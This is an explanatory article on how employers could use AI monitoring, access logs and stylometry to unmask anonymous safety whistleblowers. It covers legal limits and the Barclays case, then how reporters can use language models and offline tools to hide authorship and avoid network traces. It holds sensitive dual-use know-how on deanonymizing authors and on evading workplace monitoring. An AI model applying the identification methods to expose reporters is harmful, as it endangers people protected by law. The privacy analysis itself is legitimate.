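Eight of the ten models also accused Chris, whose account Jax had broken into after tricking him over the phone. The login came from an unfamiliar device on a home internet connection, while Chris kept working normally on his own devices. Some of the models that accused Chris cited this evidence, even though it cleared him. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 detected that another person had used the account. This was a single simulation of a small company, and newer models may do better.

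### Benchmarks have no category for lawful reporters

Tasha, a simulated employee, writes passive-aggressive Slack messages, reads other departments' tickets and logs in at odd hours, but never sends data out of the company. Flynt still counts her as a threat, so a model that flags her is scored as correct. This should worry anyone who plans to report a safety problem, because a real employee who behaved this way might be planning sabotage, but might also be angry about a safety failure and trying to find out how far it had spread.

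The CERT data has a similar problem. Song and Zheng describe one of its malicious groups, the "Wikileaks leavers". These simulated employees sign in outside office hours, plug in portable storage, send data to the WikiLeaks site and later quit. An employer would have good reason to investigate such people, and many of these uploads would be illegal. But the benchmark has no group who collect documents in the same way and take them lawfully to a regulator.

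Neither the benchmarks described here nor Kausar and colleagues' own simulation labels lawful reporters separately from thieves. The simulation's five insider scenarios all involve an attack, such as stealing files or taking over an administrator's account. Published precision and recall figures therefore don't measure how often a detector would flag someone preparing a safety report. In some cases, flagging a person who behaves like a reporter would improve the detector's score.

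Researchers could fix this fairly easily by adding simulated employees who complain about a danger, save the relevant documents and contact a lawyer or regulator. They could then report how often each detector flags those employees, along with the share of thieves it catches.

### Four reporters among 104 people

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag other people, because reporters are so rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 5 are preparing safety reports. The detector flags 80% of the reporters and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 4 reporters and about 100 other people, so only about 4% of those on the list are reporters. (The example leaves out any real thieves, who may also be on the list.)

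The false alarm rate makes more difference than the recall:

| False alarm rate | Other people flagged | Reporters flagged | Reporters' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (the best models in Flynt's test) | 210 | 4 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| 0.04% | 4 | 4 | 50% |

Raising recall to 100% at a 1% false alarm rate would add only one reporter to the list, and reporters would still make up about 5% of it.

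False alarms also accumulate. If 1% of innocent employees were flagged each month, independently of other months, about 11% of them, or over 1,100 people, would be flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.99¹²). The real number would probably be lower, because the same people tend to do the same unusual things and be flagged again.

A Purview demonstration screen in Christl's study shows a scan of 23,000 employees in which 1.3%, or about 300 people, had carried out "potential data leak activities". An employer can run this kind of scan before setting up any policy, although Microsoft's *Enable analytics in insider risk management* describes the results as anonymous totals.

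A long list of false alarms makes a reporter somewhat harder to identify, but it is bad for everyone else on the list, since an analyst may read their files and messages. The reporter also becomes easier to identify once a report arrives, because the company can check which of the 104 people knew the facts in it.

### Who can see through the safeguards

Microsoft Purview's four main built-in safeguards are pseudonyms, separate roles for different staff, indicators that stay off until an administrator selects them, and audit logs. They offer useful protection against a curious colleague on the security team, but much less against an employer determined to identify someone.

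By default, analysts see a label such as "AnonIS8-988" instead of a name. An administrator can change this in the settings, which reveals the names of everyone with a current or past alert. According to Microsoft, names can also appear while the pseudonyms are on:

- in the dashboard of the Triage Agent, a tool that prioritises alerts;
- in the details of an activity, and in the contents and metadata of files;
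- in alerts that the employer exports through Microsoft's programming interface;
- in cases that the employer sends to eDiscovery.

An analyst who opens an email signed "Maya" can identify the sender even if the software shows a pseudonym. Conversations with AI assistants create the same risk. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that analysts would be able to read AI prompts and responses connected with an alert even when pseudonyms were on. An employee who asks the company's assistant for help with a safety complaint could easily mention their job, team or manager.

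Pseudonyms do little to protect someone the employer already suspects. In a related Microsoft product, Defender for Cloud Apps, an administrator can look up a known employee's pseudonym and then investigate that person's activity. The employer may also have other ways to read the same records. Privacy International's *WFH* reported in 2022 that features in Office 365 could let employers access all communications and activity on Microsoft's services without employees knowing.

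Purview has separate roles for writing policies and investigating cases, which should make misuse harder because neither role can do the other's job. But an employer can put everyone into a single role group with nearly all of the separate roles' powers. Microsoft describes this as the easiest way to get started for organisations that don't need separate permissions. Christl argues that this advice undermines Microsoft's own privacy model.

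The audit log is the hardest safeguard to avoid. It records who changed a policy, added a person or viewed somebody's activity, and Christl found that the employer can't disable it. If an administrator investigated Maya, the log should show it. But Maya can't read the log, and the people who can may work for the executive who ordered the search. Christl therefore argues that worker representatives, or auditors independent of management, should check how the employer uses the system.

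## How reliable the combined evidence is, and when using it is unlawful

An employer with a shortlist from its access logs and a writing-style match still has to decide how much the two are worth together. Bayes' rule gives the answer, provided the numbers that go into it are sound:

odds after a clue = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the clue is if the suspect wrote the report than if someone else did. If a method matches true authors 60% of the time and innocent colleagues 2% of the time, a match has a likelihood ratio of 30. Odds of 1 to 3 mean a one in four chance.

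### Combining an access log with a style match

Suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees is equally likely to have written a report. The odds that Ana wrote it are then 1 to 999. A style comparison finds that the report's wording is 50 times more likely if Ana wrote it than if any of the others did. Her odds become 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%, so someone else probably wrote the report even though the match seems strong.

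Suppose the access log shows that 40 people, including Ana, opened a file that the report's author must have read. Before the style comparison, the odds that Ana wrote the report are 1 to 39. The comparison raises them to 50 to 39, a probability of about 56%.

The log has a likelihood ratio of about 26, because the author is certain to be among the 40, while any other employee has a 39 in 999 chance, or about 4%. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 26 and then by 50 gives the same 56% probability, and the order of multiplication makes no difference.

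It is usually not certain that the reporter is one of the 40, because the reporter may have heard about the file from a friend. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the reporter is outside the 40, and that outsiders' writing resembles the report no more than the other 39 people's writing does. Each of the 40 then starts at 2%. Ana's weight is 0.02 × 50 = 1, the other 39 together have 0.78, and the outsiders have 0.2. Her probability is 1 / (1 + 0.78 + 0.2), or about 50%.

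In this example the style match is stronger evidence than the log. In practice the log is often stronger, because each extra fact in the report can shorten the list of candidates again. In the earlier biology test case, four facts cut the list from 3,000 staff to three, a factor of 1,000. A ratio of 50 for the style match is also high for telling colleagues apart, since style methods did much worse when the candidates wrote about the same topics. Within a team, a ratio of 5 may be more realistic.

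| Evidence | Probability for the leading suspect |
|---|---|
| Style ratio of 50, all 3,000 staff as suspects | 2% |
| Style ratio of 5, 40 suspects, 20% chance that the author is someone else | 9% |
| No style evidence, three suspects, 34% chance that the author is someone else | 22% (each of the three) |
| Style ratio of 5, the same three suspects | 58% |

### How the calculation goes wrong

Multiplying the ratios works only if the clues are independent. Suppose the 40 people who opened the file are mostly biologists, and the software matched Ana because her emails and the report are both full of laboratory terms. The ratio of 50 compares her with an average employee. A ratio comparing her with other biologists might be only 3, which would make her probability 7% instead of 56%. A cruder version of this mistake is to count the same event twice, for example by treating an insider-risk alert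 about a download and the log entry for that download as two clues.

Investigators can also make the mistake of treating a match as probable proof of guilt because matches are rare (the prosecutor's fallacy). As with insider-risk alerts, false matches add up across a workforce. If one innocent employee in 1,000 would match a report's style, about three would match among 3,000 staff. Even if the author matches too, each of the four has at most a 25% chance of being the author.

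Assuming that the author must be one of the candidates also makes the evidence against the top match look stronger than it is. In Ana's case, raising the chance of an outside author from 20% to 60% would lower the probability that she wrote the report from about 50% to 34%. The employer can seldom measure the chance of an outside author, so may be tempted to leave it out.

A newer problem is that language models can write a persuasive case against the wrong person. If asked what suggests that Ben wrote the report, a model may cite his semicolons, his doubts about the launch and a late night in the office. All of this may be true, but the model has not checked how many of Ben's colleagues fit equally well. Some of the models in Flynt's simulation made a similar mistake when they accused Chris, the employee whose account had been hijacked.

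An investigator can test for this by asking the model for the case against someone who could not have written the report. If that case is about as convincing as the one against Ben, neither is strong evidence. A better test is to run the whole method on old documents by the same 40 people, with the names hidden, and count the errors.

### People wrongly accused

There seems to be no public case yet of an employer using AI to accuse the wrong person of making a safety report. That is only slightly reassuring, because an employer has no reason to announce such a mistake, and the employee may never learn why a promotion fell through.

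Combined evidence has pointed to the wrong person before. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, suspicion fell on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at an Army laboratory that studied dangerous germs and who had written an unpublished novel about a biological attack. In a 2003 *Vanity Fair* article, Don Foster, an English professor known for identifying authors by their style, made a case linking Hatfill to the letters. The Justice Department cleared Hatfill in 2008, after agreeing to a settlement with him worth $5.8 million.

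In one workplace case, the employer acted on even less evidence. In 2006, police chiefs in Paterson, New Jersey, demoted a detective, Jeffrey Heffernan, after another officer saw him holding a campaign sign for the mayor's opponent. He was collecting it for his bedridden mother. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that he could sue even though his superiors were wrong to think he supported the opponent. The ruling rested on the First Amendment, which binds only government employers.

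A civil court generally requires a claim to be more likely true than not, and a criminal court requires much stronger proof. A manager can quietly move somebody off a project without meeting any standard of proof. A manager could also block the promotions of all three suspects in the table based on a 22% suspicion of each. At least two of them would be innocent, and there is a 34% chance that all three would be.

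### European limits on identifying a reporter

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it covers. It also protects anonymous reporters who are later identified, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true and used a permitted route.

The European Union's *Provisions applicable to internal and external reporting*, a chapter of the Directive, allows only the staff authorised to handle reports to learn who the reporter is, unless the reporter explicitly consents. The same rule covers any other information from which somebody could deduce the reporter's identity "directly or indirectly". A compliance officer who sent a hotline report to the security team for style analysis would therefore probably break this rule, because the text itself can identify the author. The rule exempts disclosures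 that the law requires in official investigations or court proceedings.

However, this is a duty not to disclose an identity, and it doesn't expressly forbid a company from working out who wrote a report that reached it some other way, such as through a newspaper. The European Union requires member states to penalise anyone who retaliates, hinders reporting or breaches confidentiality, but leaves the details to each state, and some national laws are stricter.

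Spanish law treats any intentional act that tends to reveal an anonymous informant as a very serious offence, even if it fails to do so (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023). A company faces a fine of €600,001 to €1 million, and an individual €30,001 to €300,000. The authority can also bar an offender from public contracts for up to three years.

Sweden has a similar ban to protect journalists' sources. *The Freedom of the Press Act* (Riksdag, 2025) forbids public bodies from inquiring into a source's identity, unless they need to for a prosecution that the Act allows. Anyone who deliberately breaks the ban risks a fine or up to a year in prison. The journalists' union, SJF (2024), explains that the ban also applies to employers in private health care, schools and social care. It would not normally apply to a private AI company.

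Under the Directive, the court also presumes retaliation if an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, and the employer must then prove that it had good grounds. An anonymous reporter must give up their anonymity to use this rule. A colleague whom the employer wrongly blames for the report is in a worse position, because they have no report to show. The Directive does cover colleagues connected with a reporter, but it defines retaliation as harm "to the reporting person", so it does not clearly cover someone accused by mistake.

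Data protection law applies to the search itself. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a lawful basis for using staff data, must normally tell staff what it uses the data for, and may use no more data than that purpose requires. An employer would find it hard to justify profiling the writing of 3,000 people to find the author of one complaint, but much easier to justify checking which 12 people opened a stolen file.

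### American limits

US federal law has no general equivalent. Adem, Mitchell and Pontious explain in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring* that federal law restricts the interception of communications but has broad exceptions for employers that monitor their own systems. Courts look at whether the employer gave notice, how far it searched and whether the search was proportionate. New Jersey's Supreme Court found that an employee could expect privacy for emails to her lawyer on a company laptop, where the employer's monitoring policy was ambiguous. The ruling helps a reporter who has already contacted a lawyer, but not one whose chat messages the company compares with an anonymous report.

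The closest federal rule concerns reports to the SEC, the securities regulator. Rule 21F-17, in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. It could cover a report that an AI company misled investors about a safety problem, but it would not cover a report about a dangerous model that involved no securities violation.

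The SEC applied the rule to the bank HomeStreet in 2017. Accounting Today's *HomeStreet Settles Hedge Accounting Violations with SEC* describes how the bank received a request for documents, assumed a whistleblower had prompted it and tried to identify them. The bank told one suspected employee that it could refuse to pay their legal costs during the investigation. It also demanded that former employees waive any whistleblower award or risk losing their severance pay. Jina Choi, an SEC regional director quoted in CFO's *HomeStreet Treasurer Charged* (2017), said that companies that look for the whistleblower instead of checking for illegal conduct are "severely missing the point".

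HomeStreet settled without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2017). The bank combined its search with threats and waivers, so the case doesn't establish that a quiet search alone would break the rule. The SEC has also objected to an employer making departing staff declare, as a condition of separation pay, that they had filed no complaint with any federal agency (Mondaq, *Has the SEC Put the Proverbial Horse Before the Cart*). Anyone who had filed one would have had to lie, give up the money or reveal themselves.

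California's AI law SB 53 does not expressly ban trying to identify the author of an anonymous report. A lawyer could argue that a company that runs its hotline reports through authorship software isn't offering an anonymous process. If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

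An older California law better protects people wrongly suspected of making a report. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers from retaliating against an employee because they *believe* the employee has reported, or may report, a breach of the law. Ana could rely on it even if Ben wrote the report, but not if the report concerned a danger that broke no law.

### The Barclays case

The best-documented attempt to unmask an anonymous author involved Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. In June 2016, the bank received two letters criticising its hiring of a senior executive. "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a shareholder, signed the first, which also concerned how Staley had dealt with earlier allegations about the executive at a previous employer. The second purportedly came from a group of employees.

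According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Staley thought the first letter fell outside the bank's whistleblowing policy, which covered only employees. He suspected that a malicious former colleague from another firm had written it. On 28 June he told Group Security to find the author. Senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal, advised against it the next day, and he stopped.

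On 8 July, the compliance department told Staley that the allegations about recruitment seemed unsubstantiated and that it would not try to identify the author. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as a whistleblowing report. Three days later he told Group Security that he had clearance, and the search resumed. By 27 July, contacts in the United States had supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. Group Security then sought video of the purchase but couldn't get it, and the search ended in August without identifying the author.

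Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, gives the New York regulator's less flattering account. A Barclays analyst got help from a US postal inspector, who was told that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved potential crime, although there was no evidence of a crime. Hamblin also says Staley pursued the writers of both letters, whereas the FCA found that he did not pursue the second because it appeared to come from staff.

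The FCA fined Staley £321,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him another £321,230 (*Final Notice*, 2018). Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus. New York fined the bank $15 million. Until the end of 2020, Barclays had to tell the British regulators about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Orrick (2018) notes that New York demanded a similar report going back to January 2017.

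The case is a weaker precedent against unmasking than the fines suggest. The FCA found that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he lacked integrity. Its main criticism was that he had a conflict of interest and took control of a matter that belonged to compliance. The bank's policy allowed it to identify an anonymous author if its investigators found the allegations both false and malicious. Staley believed they were, but he was one of the people accused and accepted that some of the older allegations about the executive were true.

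Several people could have stopped him. KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case* reports that his chief of staff attended the meeting where colleagues warned him against the search, but did not object when he resumed it. The bank had exempted its directors and most senior managers from whistleblowing training. The board learned of the search in early 2017 through another whistleblower report.

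Barclays needed outside help in 2016 because it was trying to trace an anonymous letter from its envelope. A security team could now compare the letter's text with years of staff email without contacting a postal inspector or anyone else who might question the search.

### When a leak investigation finds a protected reporter

Most of these laws restrict who may learn a reporter's name or what an employer may do to the reporter. Employers can still investigate the theft of trade secrets, and that search can be identical to a search for the reporter.

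Suppose an AI company finds its confidential test results in a newspaper and looks for the source, which it may have every right to do. Its security team lists the 12 people who opened the results and reads their messages. One of them, Maya, never spoke to the newspaper, but she had sent the same results to a regulator, and the company unintentionally learns about her report.

The company also can't easily exclude protected reporters in advance, because protection depends on facts about the person that it usually can't determine until it has found the source. Under the Directive, someone who discloses a trade secret isn't liable if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, but they remain liable if they committed a separate crime to get the information. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a secret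 in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but not for giving the secret to a newspaper.

Employers can reasonably argue that this is why they must be free to search. A company that waited for proof of bad motives could lose its model to a spy. Anonymous allegations can also be malicious, and the Directive itself guarantees the accused the presumption of innocence and access to their file.

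This is a good argument for tracing stolen model files but a poor one for tracing the author of a hotline report, because the company already has the allegation and can check it against the test results without knowing who sent it. The author's motive matters little, since a spiteful report about a failed test may still be accurate. Cases are harder when a document contains both evidence of a danger and details that a competitor or spy could use, because the employer has a real reason to look for the source, and the source may have had a good reason to disclose it.

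A ban on retaliation is limited because it applies only after the employer has identified the reporter and done something the reporter can prove. Spain's approach applies earlier, but its most serious offence requires intent, so a company could say it was looking for a thief, not the reporter.

The search may turn up another reason to dismiss the reporter, and the Directive leaves reporters liable for acts unrelated to their report. Maya could reply that colleagues who broke the same rule kept their jobs, but she would need the company's records to prove it.

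## Rewriting a report to hide its author

Most legal protection starts only after an employer has identified somebody, so a reporter has good reason to make the text harder to trace before sending it. This means disguising their writing style, which researchers call adversarial stylometry, and removing facts that only a few people knew. Language models help a lot with disguising style, but they can't reliably pick out the facts that could identify the reporter because they don't have the employer's records to check against.

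Suppose Maya, an engineer at an AI company, drafts a short report to a regulator. Here are her draft and three ways of rewriting it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Maya's draft | Gobsmacked doesn't cover it. I re-ran the biology test on 9 March because Tom was off sick; it failed again, with harmful answers in 14% of trials. Priya told the four of us to bin the run. |
| New wording, same facts | On 9 March, I repeated the biology test because Tom was ill. The model failed again, giving harmful answers in 14% of trials. Priya instructed the four of us to discard the results. |
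| Maya's wording, fewer facts | Gobsmacked doesn't cover it. Somebody re-ran the biology test in March; it failed again, and a manager said to bin the run. |
| New wording, fewer facts | In March, the company repeated a biology test that its model had failed. The model failed again, and a manager told staff to discard the results. |

Changing only the wording removes nearly all of Maya's style, but the company can still identify her by checking the testing system's log to see who started a run on 9 March. If she instead removes facts and keeps her wording, the log is less useful, but a colleague might recognise her use of "gobsmacked".

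The version with both changes still points to four people, plus anyone they told, because only those four heard Priya's instruction. If 30 people can open the test records, Maya could hide among them by reporting only that a failed run from March is missing, but she would have to leave out her evidence that a manager ordered staff to discard it.

Some rewriting systems change only style. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, describe one for sharing students' forum posts with researchers. It reduces each post to bullet points and a template of its structure, then has a model rewrite it in the manner of students with similar styles. The model produces five versions, each imitating different students, and the system keeps the one closest to their average style. Attribution methods were less accurate on the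 rewritten posts than on the originals. The system doesn't remove personal information, which the researchers tell institutions to do separately.

### A rewriting tool for whistleblowers

Staufer and colleagues, who devised the COLOURIFICS example, built a tool that attempts both tasks. It has four steps:

1. Rate the risk of each term. By default, pronouns, dates, sums of money and the names of people, places and organisations are high-risk. Misspellings and surprising words are medium-risk, and ordinary nouns, adjectives and adverbs start at the lowest level.
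2. Let the reporter adjust the ratings. Only the reporter may know that nobody else in the office uses a certain abbreviation.
3. Generalise or delete. A medium-risk "car" becomes a "vehicle". A high-risk name becomes "certain person", a pronoun becomes "somebody", and a high-risk noun disappears along with the phrase around it.
4. Paraphrase. A language model, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, turns the broken text into fluent, neutral prose. The tool can also bar the model from using particular words or their synonyms.

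To test how well this hides style, the researchers rewrote 130 film reviews by each of 62 people under 12 different settings. Attribution software identified the right reviewer for 98.81% of the original reviews, but only 31.22% of those rewritten under one of the most protective settings. Random guessing would be right about 1.6% of the time, so the rewritten reviews still contained plenty of evidence about who wrote them.

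The researchers also report that the tool preserves up to 73.1% of a text's meaning. This figure is a similarity score of 0.731 between numerical representations of the original and rewritten texts, so it doesn't mean that 73.1% of the facts survived. They got this score with a smaller model and less random rewriting than they used for the other result, so a reporter can't expect both results at once.

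Likelihood ratios give a better idea of the remaining risk. Before rewriting, the software was about 5,000 times more likely to match a review to a particular person if that person had written it, assuming its mistakes were spread evenly across the other reviewers. After rewriting, it was about 28 times more likely. Even at a ratio of 28, a match would raise the probability that one of ten equally likely suspects was the author from 10% to 76%. Colleagues would probably be harder to tell apart than film reviewers, but the test used older attribution methods than an employer could use now.

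The researchers also tried the tool on a whistleblower's testimony to a US House committee about the Hunter Biden tax investigation. The tool removed references to the witness's husband and sexual orientation, and in one passage changed "thousands of hours" to "considerable time". The researchers concluded that it had dealt with the risks they had identified. But the rewritten text still includes "I had opened this investigation", with only the year removed, so anyone who could look up who opened the case could identify the witness.

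### Paraphrasing against newer methods

Zhang and Zhang adapted their attribution method, SALA, to help hide a text's author. SALA explains which features of a text led it to an author, and their system converts that explanation into rewriting instructions for a model. If long sentences and specialist terms exposed the author, for example, the instructions are to shorten the sentences and replace the terms. Zhang and Zhang compared this guided rewriting with a plain request to paraphrase.

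| | Spotting one journalist's articles (F1) | True author in the top three, with no target list |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Plain paraphrasing worked well when SALA searched a large pool of authors, but made little difference when it checked for a particular person, which is closer to what an employer with a shortlist does. Guided rewriting worked much better, reducing the score almost to the level of guessing. However, the researchers tested it only against SALA, whose explanations had guided the rewriting. An employer that measured different features might do better at identifying the author.

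An employer could also retrain its attribution software on rewritten samples, as it can with disguised code. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Google reviews by nine people. The paper's system gives a small language model five samples of somebody's writing and asks it to describe the person's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrites new texts without those habits.

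Rewriting the reviews reduced the attribution software's F1 score (out of 100) from 77 to 21. After the researchers retrained the software on rewritten reviews, it scored 35. Rewriting still cut the original score by more than half, but it was considerably less safe than the first result suggested.

A reporter may not need to give the model samples of their own writing. Khan and colleagues also tried telling it only to write in a neutral style, and before any retraining this worked about as well as giving it a description of the author's style. F1 was 23 on the Google reviews and 24 on blog posts by ten people with the neutral instruction, compared with 21 and 26 with the description. A plain paraphrase, with no mention of style, was less effective, at 29 and 37.

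Desai and colleagues ran the most relevant test against frontier models. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make each author's style less identifiable while preserving the content, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon to identify the original authors.

| Type of text | Author named before rewriting | Author named after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews (both models) | 41% | 15–16% |
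| Public peer reviews (both models) | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments (Opus 5.5) | 17% | 10% |
| Stories (Argon) | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers (Opus 5.5) | 35% | 31% |

The private peer reviews are the closest to a safety report, and rewriting protected their authors most. It barely protected people who wrote research papers, probably because the subjects still identified them. Well-known writers also remained easy to identify. For 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, Opus 5.5 named the author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

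These results may understate how well an employer could identify a report's author. The models had no list of suspects and no rewritten samples to learn from, and the paraphrasing test left out Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in the study at naming authors.

### What remains after software removes the names

Paraphrasing a report usually leaves clues in its content. In the public peer reviews that Desai and colleagues studied, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 80% of the time when the review cited the reviewer's own work, and 17% of the time when it didn't. A safety report that mentions "the concerns in the February launch memo" creates a similar risk if its author also wrote the memo.

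Many organisations use software that removes names, addresses and other personal details. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested how much information such tools leave behind. They broke records into single claims and gave three reworded claims from one record to an attacker, who used search software to find the matching record in the cleaned-up collection. They then measured how much of the original information that record still revealed.

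They ran the test on patient descriptions from medical exam questions:

| Treatment | Information still exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal information | 74% |
| GPT-4o removes personal details, then paraphrases | 67% |
| GPT-4o repeatedly guesses personal attributes and removes the clues | 47% |

The Azure tool reduced exposure by only 11 percentage points compared with no treatment. Adding a paraphrase reduced it slightly more, but made the records look much safer than they were when measured only by comparing words. The most effective treatment in this table had the model act as an attacker first, so that it removed revealing details whether or not they were names.

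An employer is in a similar position to the attacker in this test, since it knows things about its staff and looks for someone who fits the report. The attacker's task was easier in one way, because the right patient was always in the collection, whereas a report's author may not be on the employer's list. But an employer also has access logs, which the attacker lacked.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) found a similar weakness in anonymised interview transcripts. After they masked names and similar details, at least one of their AI attackers still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of a sample. This scoring is generous to the attackers, because someone without the answers wouldn't know which of several conflicting names was right.

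Their study also suggests that reporters should be careful when using AI to check their drafts. When told to respect privacy, some models named nobody but still found the right person in their search results for up to 62% of transcripts. So Maya may still be easy to find even if a model declines to name who wrote her report. She would learn more by asking which details could narrow the list of authors, then comparing the answer with what she knows about the company's records.

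### What rewriting costs the report

Vague details are harder to investigate. If Maya's company runs 20 safety tests a day, a regulator that knows the exact date has 20 tests to check, and one that knows only the month has about 600. If the report also says the test involved biology, that might drop to 30, which is manageable. If it says only "a safety test earlier this year", the regulator would have thousands to check.

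A reporter can limit this loss by choosing the most precise description that is still safe. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that automates this choice for text already marked as sensitive. For "9 March", the method might suggest "early March", "March" and "spring". A model then tries to guess the original from each replacement and the surrounding text, and the system keeps the most informative replacement for which the guess fails. On court cases, this raised the risk of identifying someone by less than one percentage point compared with deleting the details.

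All the replacements are meant to be true. This matters in a safety report because some other tools replace real names or places with invented ones, which a regulator might waste weeks looking for. But the guessing model doesn't have access to the employer's logs, so it couldn't detect that only one person ran a biology test in early March. Maya would have to spot that herself.

Paraphrasing can also introduce errors. Staufer and colleagues ran their tool on 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and found that the model added about five new names, numbers or other details per case. Some were harmless, but 43.3% of the rewritten cases contained new article numbers, 20.5% new dates and 4.7% people who did not appear in the original. The model was small and is now old, so a current one would probably do better.

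Their tool also damaged the tax testimony. The witness had said that "DOJ Tax", a division of the Justice Department, first approved charges and then refused them. In the rewritten version, "proper noun" decided to "defer the approval". A reader can't tell who made the decision, and "defer" makes it sound more like a delay than a reversal.

A small error in a paraphrase can discredit a whole report. If 9 March became 19 March, the company could truthfully reply that it ran no biology test that day. If it did run one then, it might suspect the wrong engineer. After the last rewrite, Maya needs to check every date, number and name against her draft.

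Stronger mathematical protection currently makes the text even less useful. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what an observer sees, usually by adding random noise. In Khan and colleagues' blog test, the strictest version reduced F1 from 66 to 7 but made the text almost unreadable. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words, rose from 41 to 8,770. Xin and colleagues had a model answer medical questions using patient notes. It got 69% right with the original notes, 44% with no notes, and about 42% with notes generated under differential privacy.

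A recipient might also distrust a report that reads like AI output, especially if they receive many fake reports. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on texts in which AI had written up a person's ideas. It identified the prose as AI-written 81% of the time and the ideas as a person's 99% of the time. Hotline staff who worry about fabricated reports therefore have no good reason to reject every report that a model has reworded.

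### Where to do the rewriting

A reporter who rewrites a draft with AI gives the original version to whoever runs the model.

| Where the model runs | Who may hold the draft | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's AI assistant | The employer, along with the user's account and the time | The employer can search it |
| An outside AI service | The provider, often with the user's real identity | A court could order disclosure, or the provider could be the employer |
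| A personal device, offline | The reporter | Smaller models may make more mistakes |

The employer's AI assistant is the worst choice for rewriting the report. If it logs prompts, the company may have Maya's draft in her own words, including every fact she later removed. A search by meaning could then match that draft to the finished report.

An employer can't normally search an outside service, but the provider may keep the conversation. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company "could be required to produce" users' most sensitive chats in a lawsuit. For staff at AI companies, the provider may also be their employer. An OpenAI employee who used ChatGPT at home would be sending the draft to their employer's servers.

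Some services forward prompts to an AI provider without the user's name or network address. The provider still sees the text and can compare it with conversations the same person had while logged in. Pham and colleagues simulated this by treating users' older conversations as identified and their latest ones as anonymous. They correctly linked at least one anonymous conversation to its author for 50–75% of about 30 programmers who used coding assistants, and for at most about 10% of general chatbot users. In both groups, they allowed false matches for up to 10% of people with no identified history.

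Rewriting the prompts made almost no difference to these results. Programmers may be easier to link because they return to the same projects, and a safety researcher who regularly asks a chatbot about the same test could be easier to link for the same reason. So a service that hides the user's address, though better than a named account, may not be enough for someone with a long history with the provider.

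A worker who runs the model on a personal device doesn't have to send the draft to anyone, provided that the software works offline and doesn't back up its history elsewhere. The model doesn't have to be large. Khan and colleagues used one with 3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), and Pilán and colleagues used one with 7 billion. In *Occluded Oculus*, Dilworth (2026) rewrote text with a 9-billion-parameter model on his own computer to keep the text away from cloud services that might train on it. At four bits per parameter, these models take up roughly 1.5 to 4.5 gigabytes, which many ordinary laptops can hold.

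Local software can still contact the internet. Staufer and colleagues' tool can look up terms in Wikidata, a public database, to find more general replacements, but they warn that these queries might expose confidential information. The tool also works offline, though slightly less well. Running any of these models on a work laptop could reveal who wrote the report, because the employer may be recording the screen.

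## Submitting a report without leaving network or device traces

Sending even a carefully rewritten report can expose its author, because it creates records on the device, on the network and at the receiving end. Encryption protects the text in transit, but it can't hide the text from software on the sender's computer, and it usually doesn't hide who contacted whom, or when.

### What an employer can see

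Suppose Maya, the engineer with a failed biology test to report, fills in a regulator's web form on her work laptop at 22:14 on a Tuesday. Her employer could find out in several ways:

- Monitoring software can capture her screen or keystrokes, so it records the report while she is still typing it.
- The company may inspect web traffic. It installs its own certificate on work laptops, which lets a company server decrypt the traffic, scan it for malware or confidential files, and encrypt it again before passing it on. Maya's browser still shows a secure connection.
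- Even without inspection, the network usually reveals the site's name, the time and the amount of data sent.

If Maya used her own phone on the office Wi-Fi, the company could still see the site's name, the time and the amount of data. If she used mobile data instead, the company would see nothing unless it had installed management software on the phone.

Someone monitoring a network can normally see which site a person visits but not which page. A visit to a tip page at "newspaper.com/tips" therefore looks like ordinary reading, while a visit to "tips.newspaper.com" shows that the person went to the tip page.

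Encrypted email has the same weakness. It hides what two people wrote but not that they were in touch, as the Tow Center's *Legal Protections of SecureDrop* points out. For the person reporting, exposing the contact may be more dangerous than exposing the content. If the company's log shows one employee connecting to the regulator's site on the night the report arrived, the company can probably identify who sent it without reading the message.

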